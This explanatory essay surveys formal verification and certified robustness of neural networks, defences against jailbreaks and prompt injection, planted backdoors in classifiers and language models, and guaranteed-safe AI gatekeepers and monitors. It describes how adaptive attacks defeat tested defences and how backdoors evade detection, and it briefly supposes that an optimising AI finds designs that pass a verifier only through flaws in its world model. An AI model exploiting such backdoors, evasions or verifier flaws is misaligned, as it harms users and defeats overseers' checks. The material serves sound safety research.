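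Goldbach's conjecture is a good example. A number near $N$ is prime with a probability of roughly $1/\ln N$. If the two numbers in each pair that adds up to $N$ are prime independently of each other, the expected number of ways to write $N$ as a sum of two primes is about

$$\frac{N}{2(\ln N)^2}.$$

For $N = 4 \times 10^{18}$, the limit of the computer searches, this is about $10^{15}$. An even number of that size with no such pair would be an incredible coincidence. The estimate can be refined, because the two numbers in a pair are not quite independent. If $N$ is divisible by 3 and one of them is not, the other is not either, so such an $N$ has about twice as many pairs as a similar number that is not divisible by 3. The argument is an excellent reason to believe the conjecture, but a proof checker would not accept it.

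Applied to a network, this approach would put the sum of 10,000 random errors at around 100 rather than 10,000, so Gross and colleagues suggest using it to deal with the noise. Practical results are still limited. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated the probability of very rare outputs in small language models. One group of methods searched for inputs that produce the output, and another extrapolated from the model's internal numbers, which is closer to a heuristic argument. Both groups did better than random testing, and the search methods did best.

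The presumption of independence is most dangerous in the cases that matter most for safety. If someone has trained a model to misbehave after a secret phrase, the estimate will omit this behaviour until an argument includes its connection to the phrase. People can also push the estimate up or down by choosing which connections to mention. A sound proof avoids both problems because it has to cover even the connections that nobody noticed.

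### Whether intelligibility can be proved

A proof can establish that an explanation reproduces a network's behaviour over a stated range of inputs, but not that an inspector understands the explanation or that it is the most helpful of several correct ones. A proof's length is only an indirect sign of understanding, because a short proof may use structure that no person can put into words. Similarly, proof checkers accepted the November 2026 Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis although nobody can explain why it works.

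Intelligibility is therefore mainly a means to proving other properties. Understanding a network helps an auditor choose which claims to try to prove, and in the experiments of Gross and colleagues it made proofs millions of times shorter. The applicant whom the bank rejected would instead use it to learn the real reason for the decision. A theorem that address plays no part would rule out only one bad reason.

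## Resistance to manipulation: certified bounds and adversarial attacks

Bostrom and Yudkowsky called resistance to manipulation nearly the whole criterion of information security, and wrote that machine learning journals seldom discuss it. A smuggler, for example, might search for a shape that hides a pistol from an airport scanner. Researchers have since written thousands of papers on such resistance, and robustness is now one of the properties they most often try to prove about neural networks.

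### Why random tests miss what an attacker finds

Suppose the scanner's makers test it on 30 million bags containing pistols, and it catches every pistol. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 10 million pistols in bags packed like those. But smugglers may pack differently from the testers. If one arrangement in a trillion hides the pistol, random tests will almost certainly never include it, but a smuggler who finds it can use it on every flight and sell it to others.

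Finding such an arrangement can be much easier than its rarity suggests. For example, a detector might add up 5,000 pixel values, subtract 5,000 others, and raise the alarm if the result is high enough. Randomly moving each pixel up or down by one brightness level typically changes the result by about 100, and fewer than one in $10^{22}$ such changes alters it by 1,000 or more. An attacker who knows which pixels are added can lower those by one level and raise the others by one, which reduces the result by 10,000 on the first attempt.

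Real networks often behave roughly like simple sums when the input changes only slightly, and an attacker can use the same calculation that developers use for training to find which way to change each pixel. In Gross and colleagues' proofs, allowing for the worst combination of small errors was overly pessimistic because the real errors mostly cancelled out, but here an attacker deliberately produces the worst combination.

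### Certified robustness

A defender therefore wants a theorem about every change of some kind. Let $f(x)$ be the class that a network assigns to an input $x$. The network has certified robustness at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if someone has proved that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The double bars stand for the size of the change, which researchers usually measure in one of two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

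The definition of robustness does not require the answer to be right, so a scanner that approves every bag is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and with a certificate. This share is measured on a sample of ordinary inputs, so the airport would still have to compute a certificate for a particular bag to know that the bag is covered.

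No useful classifier can be robust at every input. If one image gradually turns into another of a different class, the classifier's decision has to switch somewhere along the way, and a very small change to an image near that point can alter the decision.

### A bound worked by hand

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get a certificate. It passes a range of values through the network instead of a single number. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero:

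$$y = \text{relu}(a+b) - \text{relu}(a-b),$$

where $a$ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and $b$ anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

1. The sum $a+b$ lies between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7.
2. The difference $a-b$ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU units leave them unchanged.
4. The output $y$ therefore lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

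This certifies that $y$ is always above 0.5, but not that it is always above 0.7, which is also true. Since both units pass their inputs on unchanged, $y$ equals $(a+b)-(a-b) = 2b$, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval bound propagation is thus sound but incomplete. It misses the tighter bounds because it treats the two units as if they had separate inputs. To get $y = 0.6$, $a$ would have to be 0.9 in the first unit and 1.1 in the second.

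One remedy is to cut the range of $a$ into four equal pieces and repeat the calculation on each. The lower bound is then 0.75 on every piece, which certifies that $y$ is above 0.7. This works well with two inputs, but cutting each of an image's 150,000 inputs in half would give $2^{150{,}000}$ pieces.

Another remedy is to keep track of formulas instead of plain ranges, in which case $a$ cancels out and the bounds on $y$ are exact. The difficulty comes when a ReLU's input $z$ might be positive or negative. If $z$ lies between −1 and 1, the tool can enclose the unit's output between two straight lines, for example

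$$0 \le \text{relu}(z) \le \tfrac{1}{2}(z+1).$$

At $z = 0$ the real output is zero but the upper line allows one half, and this slack builds up through the layers. If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem into positive and negative $z$, because the unit is exactly linear in each case. Given enough time, repeated splitting produces the exact answer.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

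*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an exact solver that avoids most of this splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. To prove a property, the solver searches for an input that violates it. If the search ends without finding one, the property holds. The solver stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would compute. It then repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times.

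Katz and colleagues used it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype replaced a 2-gigabyte table with 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each, which together took up less than 3 megabytes. The networks used the position, heading and speed of another aircraft to recommend a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or to advise "clear of conflict". Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation always leaves untested inputs between the tested ones.

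Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead. It also found an input on which one network gave advice inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Another property, which failed on 35 networks, required that "clear of conflict" never be the lowest-ranked advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. People later judged that ranking it lowest was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the specification rather than the networks.

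Verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so some proofs were bound to be slow. The solver took 4.6 days in total to prove one property for 41 of the 45 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four.

### What the best tools can verify now

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest annual contest. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. The contest still includes 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, but tools now get 116 seconds for each.

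The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude write its code over two months. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third in the overall scoring with 2,679. A deliberately simple tool solved 1,551, so nearly half the problems were no longer difficult.

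The networks in the contest ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and those in the vision transformer benchmark had fewer than 80,000. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that large language models can have hundreds of billions. These models are hard to verify because they are so large and many are closed-source, so people typically test them with many queries instead.

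The guarantees are modest even for small images. Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers trained with the latest methods for making certification easier. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200.

| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
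| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A developer who wants certificates against changes of 8/255, which people can barely see, loses about 40 percentage points of that accuracy. This is a serious loss for a scanner, because every mistake on an unaltered image is a missed weapon or a needless search.

The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one and Agate gave 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out Agate's counterexamples. Rounding is another problem. Many of the tools reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so an input very close to a decision boundary can fall on either side. A "verified" answer currently usually depends on a large and complicated program being correct. The organisers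 hope that tools will one day have to produce proofs that a separate checker can confirm, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics.

### Randomised smoothing

A different method works for networks of any size, because it needs only their outputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier $g$ from an ordinary classifier $f$. To classify an image, $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

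Suppose that $f$ gives the most common answer with probability $p$, which is more than one half. Then $g$ provably gives the same answer for every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius covers changing 1,000 of them by 9/255 each.

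To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues look for the classifier that would suffer most when an attacker shifts the image by a distance $d$. Among all classifiers with the same $p$, the worst is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the probability of the original answer falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other classifier does at least as well, so the proof requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network.

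Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the defender must estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a confidence level of 99.9 per cent. If the network gives the same answer for all $n$ copies, $p$ is at least about $1 - 6.9/n$. This is the rule of three with a stricter confidence level. Even in this ideal case, the certified radius for 100,000 copies is only about $3.8\sigma$.

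The guarantee therefore depends on both proof and testing. The formula is a theorem, but each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, so a million certificates could include about a thousand false ones.

Sampling is reliable here, even with an attacker, because the defender generates random noise after the attacker has chosen the image, so the attacker cannot control the noise. The test inputs also come from exactly the distribution that the theorem covers, which is almost never true when people test a system for general use.

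Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in 1,000 categories, when no other certified method could handle it. They certified correct answers for 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at a radius of 1 and 12 per cent at a radius of 3. Each certificate took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time, which is far too slow for screening a queue of suitcases.

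### The shape beside the pistol

None of these certificates covers the smuggler's metal shape, which changes one part of the X-ray image a great deal.

A specification can describe this trick too. Suppose the scanner makes many copies of each image, covers a different area in each, and raises the alarm if its detector finds a pistol in any copy. If one cover hides the whole shape but leaves the pistol visible, the shape has no effect on that copy, and the scanner will catch the pistol as long as its detector recognises pistols in partly covered images. In 2022 Chong Xiang and colleagues used this principle to protect object detectors against patches that hide objects from them.

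The proof takes only a few lines, but it relies on a detector that people can evaluate only by testing. The scanner will also raise more false alarms, since any one copy can trigger it. And the guarantee fails if the smuggler lays the shape on top of the pistol, or uses several shapes when the covers are designed for one.

### Certificates for text

Researchers have proved similar guarantees for language, mostly for small classifiers. In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation to certify classifiers against an attacker who may replace any word with one from a list of similar words. If each word in a 200-word film review could be any of five, there are about $10^{140}$ versions, and one calculation covers them all. Their classifiers correctly judged 75 per cent of film reviews whatever substitutions the attacker chose, compared with 8 per cent for an ordinary classifier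 under attack.

Another kind of certificate covers text that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed deleting the last word fragment, then the last two, and so on up to some limit, and running the filter on every shortened version. If the added text is no longer than the limit, one of these versions is the original request, so the attack fails whenever the filter would have caught the original. As with the scanner, the theorem makes resistance to attack depend on the filter's accuracy on requests without added text, which people still have to test.

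The 2026 competition included safeNLP, a set of 1,080 problems about text. The problems test small networks that recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, some written by another language model, and found the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contains them all. A tool then tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

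This comes closer to capturing meaning than a list of synonyms does, but a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and that model is far larger than the classifier.

The distance between two texts is a poor measure of how much their meaning differs. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning and share almost no words with the original. A guarantee that a model's answer will stay the same under small changes therefore covers some changes that should alter the answer, and it leaves out many rewordings that preserve the meaning.

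Resistance to persuasion is even harder to specify. Altering a few pixels in a picture of a pistol doesn't change the right answer, but adding text to a chatbot's prompt legitimately can. For example, a question about the fatal dose of a medicine may deserve a fuller reply if it comes from a nurse. A useful theorem would have to show that the model responds to true explanations and not to false ones, but the text alone may not reveal whether the user is a nurse.

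### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Without proofs, developers of language models rely on defences they have tested. These are meant to stop "jailbreaks", in which users get a model to break its rules, and "prompt injections", in which instructions hidden in a web page or document make a model act against its user.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried to break 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power, more than 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Two defences let through as little as 1 per cent of the attacks in a standard collection, but over 95 per cent of the adapted ones. Participants in a contest of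 more than 500 people defeated every defence they attacked, even in cases where none of the standard attacks worked.

The original tests were misleading because most used fixed collections of old attacks, or automatic attacks that were not adapted to the particular defence. A developer can block a known list of attacks without making the system any harder to attack in new ways. The same thing had happened with image classifiers, where attackers defeated most defences that had no proof behind them. Cohen and colleagues gave this history as a reason for wanting certificates.

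Nasr and colleagues make the usual security assumption that the attacker knows how the defence works and has a lot of computing power. A defence that fails against such an attacker may still stop casual misuse, and their results do not rule out better defences. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In over 3,000 hours of attempts, none of the hired attackers found a method that worked on all the forbidden questions. But four participants got past all eight levels of a public trial held soon afterwards.

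When testers fail to find a successful attack, how much that shows depends on their effort and skill, so the test results should include who attacked the system, for how long and with what access. There is no formula like $3/n$ for calculating a limit on what the next attacker can do from 3,000 hours of failed attacks.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that the usual cycle of attacking and retraining a model cannot produce a guarantee, because nobody can cover all the harmful things a general model might do. They add that people who can retrain a model can undo its safety training with fewer than 100 examples. Even a theorem about the original weights would not apply to the retrained model.

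### Flaws planted on purpose

So far this section has assumed that the people who build a network want it to resist manipulation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company could plant a "backdoor", a hidden flaw that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly altering the application, for instance by changing the last digits of the loan amount. It could then sell this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would not expose the flaw, because such altered applications almost never occur by chance.

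Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even much better tests can fail. Their proofs assume, as encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. Under such assumptions, a dishonest company can alter any classifier so that no efficient tester who can only query it will find an input on which it differs from the original. For certain simple networks, no efficient inspector can detect a planted flaw, even with all the weights and the training data.

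Certificates remain valid despite this result. If a solver has proved that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel alters a decision, no hidden flaw can make such a change alter it, whoever built the network. But the result does limit how many robust networks a verifier can approve. Suppose that honest training produces perfectly robust networks, and that dishonest training produces flawed ones that no efficient procedure can distinguish from them. An efficient verifier can't then approve the robust networks and reject the flawed ones, because that would distinguish them. If it is sound, and so rejects the flawed networks, it must also refuse to approve almost all of the robust ones.

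The 2022 constructions that hide a flaw from someone who has the weights work only for networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a class of deep networks whose first layer compresses the input at random. The honest and altered versions are so similar statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The builder of the altered version can take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. Under cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. Honest networks of this type contain such pairs too, so the dishonest builder's main advantage is knowing where they are.

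An attacker who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a flaw planted this way cannot have cryptographic protection. If training can teach the network a secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both sides could train a model to learn a simple secret rule, but neither could do so for a cryptographically hard one. However, the defender needs examples that trigger the flaw, and getting them may be the hardest part.

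### Removing a flaw without finding it

A defender might remove a planted flaw that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their approach builds on a method from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

In the simplest case, the right answer $h(x)$ is a linear function of whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so $h(x+u) = h(x) + h(u)$. Suppose a model gives the right answer for 99 per cent of inputs, and a dishonest builder has chosen where it fails. To find $h(x)$, the defender picks a random $u$, runs the model on $x+u$ and on $u$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these two inputs is completely random on its own, so the model has only a 1 per cent chance of failing on it, even if it fails on $x$.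 The result is therefore right at least 98 per cent of the time, and the defender can repeat the process with new values of $u$ and take the most common answer.

Randomised smoothing also runs a model on randomly altered inputs, but these stay close to $x$. A dishonest builder can make the model give the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. The noisy copies of that input then all get the wrong answer, and the smoothing certificate correctly guarantees that small changes to the input will not alter that answer.

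Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their defences work when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model, which may have been built maliciously. But the defender has to know how the right answers to different questions are related. With a luggage scanner, the defender would have to work out whether one suitcase contains a pistol from the scanner's answers about other, random suitcases, and nobody knows a rule for doing that.

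## Predictability: guarantees about behaviour in the world

A certificate for a luggage scanner covers one decision about one image. A general agent takes many actions, each of which changes the situation for the next, so people who live with it need to foresee much more.

An advanced AI system's exact actions are the hardest thing to predict about it. A developer can sometimes predict them by running a copy with the same weights, inputs and random numbers, but a deployed agent's inputs include whatever its users and the web send it next, which the developer cannot know in advance. And as with Deep Blue, people who could work out every action of a very capable system themselves would have little need for it.

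Limits on an AI system's actions are much easier to prove. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent control its valves. A programmer can add a filter that blocks any command to open valves 3 and 4 together, and prove that no such command gets through. The proof needs only the filter's code and a model of the computer that runs it.

The people of the town care more about whether their streets flood. The command "open valve 3" may fill a reservoir or empty one into a road, and the agent's code doesn't determine which. A proof that the streets will stay dry requires a description of the pipes, the rainfall, the ways a pump can fail and what the staff might do. This description is a world model, and any proof about consequences depends on one.

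### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Under this proposal, the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and err on the side of caution where possible.

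In symbols, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. For each state of the world $s$ and action $a$, the world model gives a set $m(s,a)$ of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification $\psi$ turns a policy and a world model into a number between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability of a flood within a year. The verifier $V_\psi$ computes that number or a range for it. For this specification, the system qualifies if

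$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq [0, r],$$

where $r$ is the largest risk people will accept.

The world model gives a set of distributions because its builders often do not know the right probabilities. If they know only that a coin has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of landing heads on each toss, they can still prove that the chance of two heads in a row is at most 36 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same approach for people. An accurate and readable model of a human being is probably infeasible, so the world model would list a range of things a person might do, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for all of them.

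An obvious specification would rule out harm, but harm is hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues define it using causal models, which describe what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Roughly, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a car brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian, and a passenger sprains a wrist. If the default is that the passenger stays unhurt, braking harmed the passenger. A rule against all harm would forbid both braking and driving on, so people still have to choose the defaults and rank some harms above others. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that applying their definition in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

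They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
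| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts that an AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using internal states too |
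| 6 | | Handwritten rules for safety in general | A calculation that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one does not correspond to level 4 on another. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. They allow a single system to mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. But a high level on one scale cannot make up for a low level on another, so a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator guarantees good behaviour only in the simulator.

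The definition does not restrict how the agent works, so the agent can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier approves its outputs before they take effect.

### A self-driving car

One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of prioritised rules in which avoiding a collision might rank above staying in lane. Its world model is a set of traffic scenarios, with models of the car's own parts, other road users, the weather and the time of day. Experts write some of these models, and software learns others from data.

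A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. The rule is that the car must never hit the vehicle in front. Both are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. In the world model, the vehicle in front can slow down by at most 8 metres per second every second. The car's brakes respond within half a second and then slow it by at least 6 metres per second every second. The model does not specify whether or when the other driver will brake.

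In the worst case, the vehicle in front stops after $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres. The car covers 10 metres before its brakes respond and another $20^2/(2 \times 6) \approx 33.3$ metres while braking. To be safe, it needs a gap of at least

$$10 + 33.3 - 25 = 18.3 \text{ metres}.$$

A short program can enforce this by overriding the neural network that normally drives the car and braking whenever the gap shrinks to the minimum for the current speeds. The proof covers every way the other driver might brake within the limit, including ways that never came up in a test.

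However, if the vehicle in front hits a stationary lorry, it may stop almost at once, and the car would need 43.3 metres. If the car's brakes slow it by only 4 metres per second every second on a wet road, it needs 35 metres even when the other driver brakes normally. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add a runtime monitor, which checks during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, a backup system with fewer rules and weaker assumptions takes over and brings the car to a safe state. A monitor that relies on the same cameras as the rest of the car will not help if those cameras miss the vehicle in front.

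The designers could always assume the worst and keep a gap of 43.3 metres. This would make the proof more reliable, but the car would be less useful because other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, recommends a similar arrangement for other systems. The verifier only has to show, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety, rather than show that the main controller will behave well for the whole journey.

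### Proof as the only path

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed guarantees of this kind throughout society. Each program would carry a proof that it meets a specification, an idea that the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. Chips would check the proof and run the program only if the proof was valid. "Provable contracts" would set the rules for each device, and "meta-contracts" would determine how people could change those rules, for instance by a vote.

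Suppose terrorists want to use AI to design a virus, make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal to require proofs of safety, the design program would not produce anything it could not prove safe for humans, and the data centre would not run an uncertified AI. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a separate proof of safety. Checking these proofs would be simple, because a checker for one widely used system of mathematics takes only 300 lines of code.

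Tegmark and Omohundro call AI that carries such proofs, on hardware that requires them, "the only hope for a guaranteed solution" to the problem of controlling AI. They argue mainly that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. But the proof applies to a mathematical model, and a real machine may do things that are impossible in the model. Omohundro gives the example of an attack called Rowhammer in a discussion beneath Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay critical of the plan. In this attack, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until the contents of nearby cells change. In the usual model of a computer, reading memory cannot change its contents.

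They also argue that a hostile AI will very likely find a way to break any system that has no proof of safety. Omohundro supports this with Gödel's completeness theorem, from which he concludes that every safety property a system has can be proved. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, and a program can be safe without its safety being such a statement. Pérez-Acle's program, which searches forever for a certificate of its own safety, is safe although it can never be approved under the rulebook. A system that hasn't been proved safe may also be safe, even if nobody can be sure of it.

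If "guaranteed" means "proved", then only a proof can guarantee a property. People disagree about whether they can prove the properties they care about most.

### What ARIA has funded

Proofs about physical behaviour already exist for narrow systems. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, which advises pilots on avoiding collisions. A reader points out in the discussion of Dickson's essay that the proof assumes the aircraft follow the advice and have no mechanical faults.

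Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to go much further with a programme that Dalrymple designed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It was meant to develop languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs, train AI to use them, and apply the results in areas such as energy networks. Its central idea was a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI's proposals through only if they met a proved safety bound.

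The second part would have given £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. For the third part, ARIA chose nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second part just before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the leading AI models kept exceeding expectations, so most of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce would probably arrive without it. Dalrymple had also expected to reject every applicant. ARIA moved the money into tools.

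It later dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and ARIA acknowledges that this assumption proved false. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had also worked on the 2024 paper, took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

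A call for proposals that closed in July 2026 offered teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify security software, and another team £2 million to £3 million to attack it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Funding both is sensible because attackers can look for faults in the assumptions behind a proof. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

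The progress ARIA described in mid-2026 was mostly groundwork. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and began working with companies to test AI tools. For now, the programme's priority is software, where a world model can be much simpler than for a power grid. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

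### Whether anyone can specify harm

Dickson doubts that anyone will soon prove that a drone never harms people or that a chatbot never misinforms them. Part of the difficulty is writing down what the proof should establish. A reader of Dickson's essay gives the example of a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To prove that a program never does this, someone would have to specify every way its actions could damage anything else.

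Omohundro answers this kind of objection by proposing to protect the server. Its owner knows what it should do, so specifying that no request can make it misbehave is much easier than specifying that a program is harmless to every server in the world. Omohundro treats DNA similarly. If synthesis machines make only sequences that a public authority has approved with a digital signature, nobody has to define harmful DNA mathematically. The theorem would be that the machine cannot run without a valid signature.

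This is a good answer when people know what they want to protect and can redesign it. The authority still has to judge which sequences are dangerous, and no proof guarantees that it judges correctly. The answer also doesn't help when a chatbot gives bad advice, because nobody can redesign the person who follows it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes this point and does not recommend the approach for making chatbots safe, since specifying safety for open-ended conversation "seems intractable".

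### Whether a world model can be accurate enough

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor was defective. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

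In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular tool for random testing, makes the related criticism that with a world model, anyone who doubted that the AI was safe must instead be convinced that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Omohundro replies that physicists already have a theory that covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have reliable models of materials and machines. Bridges built with such models can last for centuries. But Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. And a critic of Omohundro's bridge example argues that the design rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that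 someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably build one that did while following every rule.

Omohundro agrees that present engineering rules would not withstand a powerful adversary, and wants stricter ones. This weakness matters even if the AI has no wish to do harm, because an AI that searches millions of designs for one that passes the verifier may well find one that passes only because the verifier's model of the world is wrong.

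The defenders' best reply is that a world model can use limits instead of exact values. For example, it can specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof that uses this limit is valid as long as the limit is right. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies the idea to viruses. Dickson had argued that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating the whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells. The essay suggests checking whether any of the virus's proteins could let it into human cells by interacting with a protein on their surface. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 90,000 pairs to check. The gatekeeper would reject any sequence that might get in, including some useful gene therapies.

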